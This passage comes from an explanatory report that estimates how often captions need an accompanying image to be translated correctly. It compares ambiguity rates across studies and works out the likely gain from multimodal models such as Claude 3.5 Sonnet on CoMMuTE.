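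The other rows measure slightly different things. The 4.5% includes only existing translations that a model marked as wrong, so it misses captions where the translator guessed right. The 17% comes from a collection preselected for ambiguity. Subtitles can be unclear in a different way, as when a speaker says "That one" and the film shows what they are pointing at. It is also difficult to decide whether a picture is needed. When Wang and colleagues had two language models sort captions into unambiguous, settled by the text, and unresolved, the models agreed on only 79%.

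The best-supported estimate is that about 2% of ordinary captions need a picture to be translated correctly, at least from English to French. If a text-only model guesses right on half of these captions, and a multimodal model gets 82.5% of them right, which is the score Claude 3.5 Sonnet got on CoMMuTE with a plain request, the picture corrects roughly 0.65 captions in every 100. The true gain is probably smaller, because guessing a word's most common sense is right more than half of the time in real text. The picture may also introduce errors in the other 98 captions, and the fall in Claude's BLEU score on Multi30K suggests that these errors are not negligible.

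All the captions in these estimates were written about a picture. The share could be higher for product pages, manuals or messages sent with a photo, where the writer may rely on the reader seeing the image, but none of these studies measures it for such texts. The share also depends on the target language. Liu and colleagues point out that "hat" is ambiguous when translating into German, which has specific words for different kinds of hat, but not when translating into Chinese.
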